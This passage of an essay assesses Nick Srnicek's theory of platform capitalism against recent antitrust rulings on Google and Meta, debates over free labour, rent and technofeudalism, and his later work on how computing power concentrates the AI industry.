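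But the illegal part was the contracts, under which Google paid Apple, other phone makers and browser companies more than $26 billion a year, largely to be the default search engine on their products. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine and had not become dominant "by happenstance", according to JD Supra's *Google's Default Distribution Deals*, but he called default placement a "major, largely unseen advantage". Steptoe's *United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary, reports his finding that no other company had held a default search placement on an Apple or Android device for at least a decade.

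The two accounts of data can be reconciled. The experiment estimates what Bing would gain from Google's data now, while Mehta considered how years of exclusive contracts had affected competition. A search engine with more users in 2010 might have earned more, hired more engineers and become a much stronger competitor by 2024. Either way, the ruling supports Srnicek's view that Google is a monopolist better than it supports his explanation, because a company that could rely on data and network effects alone would have had little reason to spend $26 billion a year on defaults.

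In September 2025 Mehta decided on the remedies. He banned exclusive contracts, but he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that Mehta feared a ban on payments would hurt small browser companies and raise the price of phones. Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on user behaviour with qualified competitors. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* reports that the final judgment followed in December 2025 and lasts six years.

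The experiment suggests that these remedies favour the less effective measure. It found that sharing data about searches and clicks would achieve little, while getting people to try Bing could achieve much more. The payments that Mehta allowed make people less likely to try it. However, the experiment did not measure the value of the search index. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, estimates that Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest competitor's. It worries that Mehta narrowed the order so far that it may not work.

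Both sides have appealed. Google argues that people use its search engine "because they want to", and cites testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they chose it for its quality (Mulholland, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). The Justice Department and the states want the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger competition law, has asked the court to order a ban on payments for defaults. The appeals were still undecided in early December 2026, and the two sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

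Google also lost a case about the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites, and again avoided a break-up. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but let it keep the means of doing so. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, supported the government in both cases.

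### Meta and TikTok

Facebook is Srnicek's clearest example of a network effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued its owner, Meta, arguing that the company had a monopoly over services for keeping up with friends and family and had protected that monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC because it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly.

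Boasberg ruled against the FTC mainly because he concluded that TikTok belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and including it was enough to defeat the FTC's case. By then, posts from friends took up only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went on videos and other posts from strangers, much as on TikTok and YouTube. People also treated the services as substitutes. When India banned TikTok in 2020, many TikTok users there turned to Meta's apps. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

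TikTok chose videos for each user by observing what that person watched, so a newcomer could enjoy it without knowing anyone there. It therefore did not have to persuade whole groups of friends to leave Facebook. The network effect among friends still existed, but it protected something people had come to care about less. TikTok's success also counts against a simple version of Srnicek's argument about data. Facebook had far more data about Americans, but TikTok quickly collected the data it needed for a different service.

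Two facts count in Srnicek's favour. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was already a large Chinese platform company with money to spend on advertising, so this was more a contest between large companies than a victory for a small start-up. And Boasberg had to decide whether Meta was a monopolist in 2025, which does not settle whether it was one when it bought Instagram in 2012 or WhatsApp in 2014. The earlier period matters because a monopoly can do a lot of damage in ten years, even if it eventually ends.

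The authorities have not yet broken up any of these companies. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

### Shares of online advertising

To show how far monopoly had already gone, Srnicek writes that Google and Facebook received 76 per cent of online advertising revenue in the United States. This appears to be a mistake, because in the 2016 presentation by the investor Mary Meeker that he cites, 76 per cent is the two companies' share of the *growth* in online advertising. The research firm Insider Intelligence later estimated that their share of total revenue peaked at 54.7 per cent in 2017 and fell to 48.4 per cent in 2022, the first time in eight years it had been below half.

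So the two companies' share fell by about six percentage points in five years, whereas it would have risen if the market had been tipping toward them. Their revenue kept growing, but other companies' revenue grew faster, especially Amazon's. Amazon could sell ads next to its search results, where people were already looking for something to buy. Srnicek had named searches on Amazon as a threat to Google's business, and this forecast has held up better than his figure for the duopoly.

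## How have other scholars, and Srnicek, revised the argument?

Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising, and Marxist scholars disagree about who creates the wealth behind these profits. According to the free labour thesis, users do. Tiziana Terranova developed the idea in a 2000 essay on unpaid work on the early internet, and the media scholar Christian Fuchs has since produced the most detailed version.

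### Are users unpaid workers?

The thesis depends on Marx's concept of surplus value, the value workers add beyond what their employer pays them. If a worker adds £200 of value in a day and earns £120, the surplus value is £80, and the employer's profit comes out of it. Fuchs thinks Facebook's users also add value, although they earn nothing.

In *The Digital Labour Theory of Value and Karl Marx*, Fuchs measures the value of an advertising space in minutes. He divides the average time a group of users spends on Facebook by the average number of advertisements they see. If they spend 600 minutes a month and see 300 advertisements, each space is worth two minutes of labour. He also thinks users are under pressure to keep working, because anyone who leaves Facebook may miss things like party invitations.

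Srnicek rejected the thesis in his book and again, at greater length, in the chapter *Value, rent and platform capitalism* (2021). He points out that Google and Facebook sell targeted advertising space rather than the data themselves. Data brokers do sell data, but he argues that a sale is not enough to make someone's browsing capitalist production. A business would have to organise the browsing to make money and reinvest the proceeds in further production.

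Srnicek's main objection is that no market sets a standard time for chatting with friends. Marx measures value by the hours a producer of ordinary efficiency needs, so a baker who takes twice as long as other bakers cannot charge twice as much for a loaf. Fuchs calculated that Facebook received 64 billion hours of unpaid work in 2011, but Srnicek replies that this only counts the time people spent. A company could not impose a standard without spoiling the data, which are useful because people behave more or less spontaneously. Srnicek does accept that a social media manager who earns a wage by posting for a company can produce surplus value.

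Fuchs calls the focus on wages "wage-labour fetishism". Slaves and housewives have also worked unpaid for other people's benefit, and Marx counted everyone who contributes to a joint product as part of a collective worker. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only paid workers can be exploited, but it does not supply the missing standard. Slave plantations competed to sell their crops, so their owners had a reason to get more out of every hour. Housework is closer to Fuchs's case, and Marxists have long disagreed about that too.

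Srnicek's argument from the state of the economy is weaker. He says that if billions of people had become unpaid workers, capitalism should be booming, but growth has been slow. He concedes in a note that a critic could say growth would have been even slower without their work. He also plays down the unpaid-labour thesis because only a small share of large platforms depended on advertising, and he expected that share to shrink. Amazon, however, has since become a large seller of advertising too.

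If users are workers, they have a good case for demanding pay, as the Wages for Facebook campaign did. Fuchs himself prefers a universal basic income.

### Profit as rent

Srnicek says the 2021 chapter spells out arguments that the book left implicit or unfinished. The most important concerns where platforms' profits come from if users do not create them. A company can receive surplus value that it did not create. When a manufacturer borrows money, for example, its workers produce the surplus value and the bank takes part of it as interest. Srnicek argues that platforms mostly make money in a similar way, by charging rent. He defines rent, which the book did not, as income from owning or controlling a scarce asset.

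He distinguishes three kinds:

- **Intellectual property rent** comes from knowledge that others may not copy. Microsoft can charge for Windows because the state enforces its rights. In 2011 Google paid over $12 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility, whose 17,000 patents helped it in its fight with Apple.
- **Advertising rent** comes from control of personal data and of the spaces where targeted advertisements appear. Advertisers pay for these out of money they have made elsewhere.
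- **Infrastructure rent** is a charge for access to a platform, such as Amazon's cloud or the Uber app. Few companies can afford to build a competing cloud, and network effects make apps like Uber hard to replace.

Srnicek no longer thinks the book's distinction between cloud and industrial platforms goes very deep. GE's move to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds supports this.

The chapter also suggests an answer to the objection that data, unlike oil, are not used up. A landlord can charge rent for the same field every year as long as he controls access to it, and so can the owner of data. But the argument then depends on exclusive control of the data, and TikTok was able to compete with Facebook without Facebook's data.

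Srnicek's definition of rent may be too broad. The geographer Brett Christophers adds the condition that competition must be limited or absent. Srnicek leaves this out because he thinks competition affects how much rent an owner can charge, not whether the income is rent. But by his definition, a car-hire firm with ten local competitors also earns rent, so calling Uber's income rent does little to explain what is special about the company. Christophers's definition is more useful, although anyone using it has to show that each platform faces weak competition.

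Srnicek raises another difficulty. Marxists usually expect people who live on rent to hold back investment, yet the technology giants were among the biggest investors in the United States when other companies invested little. He offers two possible explanations without choosing between them. Investment may have become the speciality of a few firms, much as lending is the speciality of banks. Or platform owners may resemble landowners who attract the most profitable uses to their land, and invest to extend their property and collect more rent.

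Fuchs rejected the idea that Facebook "is a rentier" before Srnicek wrote the chapter. He argues that a landowner can let a field without doing any work on it, while Facebook would have nothing to sell if its users left. Facebook also depends on constant work by programmers and constant spending on data centres, which seems a better reason to doubt that it is a rentier. Srnicek accepts that programmers can produce surplus value when they create software, so his claim is about how much of a platform's income is rent, which he does not estimate.

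### Landlords or feudal lords?

Sadowski (2020), in *The Internet of Landlords*, compares a platform to a shopping mall. The owner invests in the building to attract business and takes a share of the value that shops and visitors generate, partly in money and partly in data about what people do there. Sadowski adds, following Christophers, that rent is usually only part of such an owner's income. This fits Amazon's cloud, whose fees are only partly rent. The comparison also answers Fuchs's point about users, since a mall needs shoppers to stay open, yet nobody thinks they work for it.

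Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, thinks the change has gone much further. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," he says in WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), and he believes rent has taken over again. In his account, companies that sell through Amazon are vassals, and people who post on social media are "cloud serfs" who add to the owners' capital without pay. He rejects the comparison between platforms and malls because a shop pays a fixed rent, while Apple takes 30 per cent of an app's sales. But many malls also charge a percentage of sales, so this difference does not show that Apple is no longer capitalist.

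Varoufakis also calculates that 35 to 40 per cent of GDP goes to platform owners as rent. This figure cannot be right. In 2024 Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined worldwide revenue of about $1.8 trillion, only about 6 per cent of American GDP, and they spent much of that revenue on wages, goods and equipment.

In the book, Srnicek had considered an earlier version of this idea, the theory that a new class rules the economy because it owns information. He saw some truth in it, but thought the companies "remain capitalist" because they face the same pressures as any other firm. In the 2021 chapter, he describes the conflict between platforms and the companies that depend on them as a struggle over surplus value within capitalism. Amazon's enormous spending on data centres supports him here, because feudal lords did not have to keep investing in their estates to stop peasants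 from leaving for better ones.

Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, suspects that Varoufakis's theory is mostly about the side effects of central banks' bond-buying. The economist Cédric Durand, who also uses the term "techno-feudalism", answered Morozov's later criticism in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025). Srnicek and Varoufakis agree that platforms drain money from the rest of the economy and make stagnation worse.

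### Gig workers and the state

Fuchs's theory is about people who post and chat, but platforms also collect data from people at work. van Doorn and Badger (2020), in *Platform Capitalism's Hidden Abode*, studied this partly by taking jobs as food couriers, and van Doorn also worked as a cleaner. A courier has to tell the app when they accept an order, reach the restaurant, pick up the food, arrive at the customer's address and hand it over. The company earns a commission on the delivery and gets a detailed record of it, for which it pays nothing extra. Van Doorn and Badger call this "dual value production".

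The company can use such records to adjust couriers' pay, and the records may also attract investors who expect the data to become valuable. The first use is more plausible, and the fall in British Uber drivers' earnings after the 2023 pricing change is at least consistent with it. The second is much less certain. Van Doorn and Badger themselves say the data's value is indeterminate, and investors may pay a high price for a company's shares because of data that never earn anything.

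Srnicek's objection to the free labour thesis is weaker against this account. Couriers already work for money, and the app measures how long each step takes, so a standard of efficient working time does exist. It is harder to settle whether the data count as a second product or just a by-product of managing the deliveries.

Van Doorn (2018) reviewed Srnicek's book in *The Parameters of Platform Capitalism*, praising its history but finding it too narrowly economic. For example, Srnicek says that employers broke the unions in the 1980s without explaining how much the Reagan government helped them. He never mentions neoliberalism, and he ignores the care and housework, much of it done by women, that keeps workers able to work. Van Doorn also thinks Srnicek misses what is new about Uber and Airbnb. Even if many such companies failed, they would change how people earn a living, and older firms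 would copy them. The temporary-work agency Randstad was already experimenting with its own platforms.

In Srnicek's defence, he says at the start that he wants to add an economic history to other people's work, not replace it, and he later wrote about housework in *After Work* (2023), with Helen Hester. His neglect of the state is more serious because it affects his predictions. Uber's costs depended heavily on how governments and courts classed its drivers. Van Doorn's expectation that the more successful lean platforms would consolidate has also held up better than Srnicek's prediction that most would fail.

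### Public platforms

Srnicek ends the book by proposing platforms "owned and controlled by the people". The state would pay for the technology and offer the service as a public utility, independent of the state's surveillance agencies. More radically, the data could help distribute resources and let people take part in democratic decisions. He thinks worker-owned co-operatives are too weak for this. They already have to work their members hard to survive in a market, and a co-operative version of Facebook would also have to overcome Facebook's data, network effects and money. He accepts that antitrust cases, privacy rules and action against tax avoidance may all be necessary, but calls them "rather unimaginative and minimal".

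Koh found this part of the book disappointing and much thinner than the rest. Van Doorn calls the proposals "little more than afterthoughts" and asks how a state-funded platform could stay independent of the state's surveillance. He also finds it unclear how public platforms would differ from co-operatives.

Part of Srnicek's case against co-operatives also applies to public platforms. A public social network would have more money than a co-operative, but at first it would have just as few users. The state could avoid this by taking over Facebook, and Srnicek writes that "perhaps today we must collectivise the platforms". But he doesn't say how a government could do this to a company with users in almost every country.

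Varoufakis's idea of interoperability deals with the network effect more directly. He has over a million followers on X but had only ten on its competitor Bluesky, so he cannot leave X without losing nearly all of his followers. If the two networks had to exchange posts, his followers on X could still read him after he moved. Srnicek might call this another modest regulation, but it would give both co-operatives and public platforms a better chance.

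### From data to computing power

In the book, Srnicek treated artificial intelligence mainly as a way for platforms to analyse data better than their competitors. Four years later, in *Data, Compute, Labour*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Srnicek (2020) argues that monopoly in AI depends at least as much on expensive computing power and scarce skilled workers as on data.

According to figures Srnicek cites, the computing power used to train the largest AI models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. One estimate put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, at $35 million. A company with more computers can also run more experiments, correct mistakes sooner and retrain its models more often as the world changes. Better models attract more users, so the loop still favours the leader, but it starts with computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent $73.5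 billion on capital projects in 2019, and Amazon alone expected to spend about three times as much in 2026.

Skilled staff were also expensive. Google's AI company DeepMind spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. High pay and access to powerful computers drew researchers away from universities. Through free software such as Google's TensorFlow, students learned to use a company's tools before they worked there. Srnicek therefore thinks big companies can use open-source software to their advantage.

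Srnicek thinks a policy of forcing companies to share data could backfire, because the giants would get more free data while everyone else would train their models on Amazon's servers. The later experiment with Google and Bing also casts doubt on data sharing. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic supports him more directly. They built leading AI models without Google's long record of searches, but they needed enormous computing power and took money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google to get it.

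### *Silicon Empires*

Srnicek develops this argument in *Silicon Empires*, which Polity published in late 2025. The publisher's summary, which appears in Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025), says that AI looks set to strengthen the big technology companies rather than disrupt them. Čerkez (2026), in *AI interregnum*, a review for the journal *Radical Philosophy*, explains that Srnicek divides the industry into four layers, with very different amounts of competition:

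| Layer | What it provides | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips for AI calculations | Nvidia has up to 92 per cent of the market for graphics processors |
| Infrastructure | Data centres and cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 64 per cent of the cloud market |
| Models | The systems behind chatbots | Strong, with as many as 96 organisations releasing models in 2023 |
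| Applications | Chatbots and other products | Strongest, and the least stable |

This is a considerable change from the earlier book. Concentration is greatest in the layers where companies need scarce chips and expensive buildings. If network effects among users were the main cause of monopoly, applications should be among the most concentrated layers, because people use them directly.

However, competition among model makers does not make them independent. Čerkez reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. Large companies have also hired away a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, which avoids a merger review. Srnicek calls this "control without ownership".

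In his newer book, Srnicek replaces the five types of platform with four strategies. Public Seminar's review describes three of them. Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy and collects rent from as many cloud customers as possible. OpenAI tries to keep its general models the most advanced, while Google, as a conglomerate, adapts AI to many industries. The fourth is Meta's "open" strategy. A company can follow several strategies at once, just as it could combine several types of platform in the earlier book. The new categories are easier to compare, however, because they all describe how a company hopes to profit from AI.

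Srnicek also gives governments a much larger role, which partly answers van Doorn. According to Čerkez, Srnicek says that a decade ago his account would have covered only the layers of the industry. Now he argues that AI companies need the state to secure energy, land and minerals, and that they want different things from it. Nvidia and Amazon gain from selling to the whole world, so they favour open trade. OpenAI and other start-ups would rather restrict foreign access to advanced chips. According to Public Seminar, Srnicek uses this conflict to explain why American policy on chip exports to China has been so inconsistent. He still explains companies by what makes them money, as he did in 2016, though this method probably gives too little weight to the president's own changes of mind.

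The Chinese state has kept more control over the companies. In late 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling $34 billion of shares, and it also fined technology companies and blocked mergers. Srnicek thinks China may do better in the long run because it concentrates on spreading AI through many industries, while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models. He takes this argument from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and does not treat the outcome as settled. China has taken this approach partly because it has trouble getting the best chips.

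The journalist Ben Wray, in Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), values the book's long view of an industry that he thinks is heading for a crisis. He doubts that a crash would bring down the largest technology companies, because of their market position and their importance to digital infrastructure. A crash could still hurt them if they depend on rent for income. Amazon can collect rent on its new data centres only if other companies earn enough to pay it, and Srnicek has argued since 2016 that many of those companies are stuck in a long downturn.
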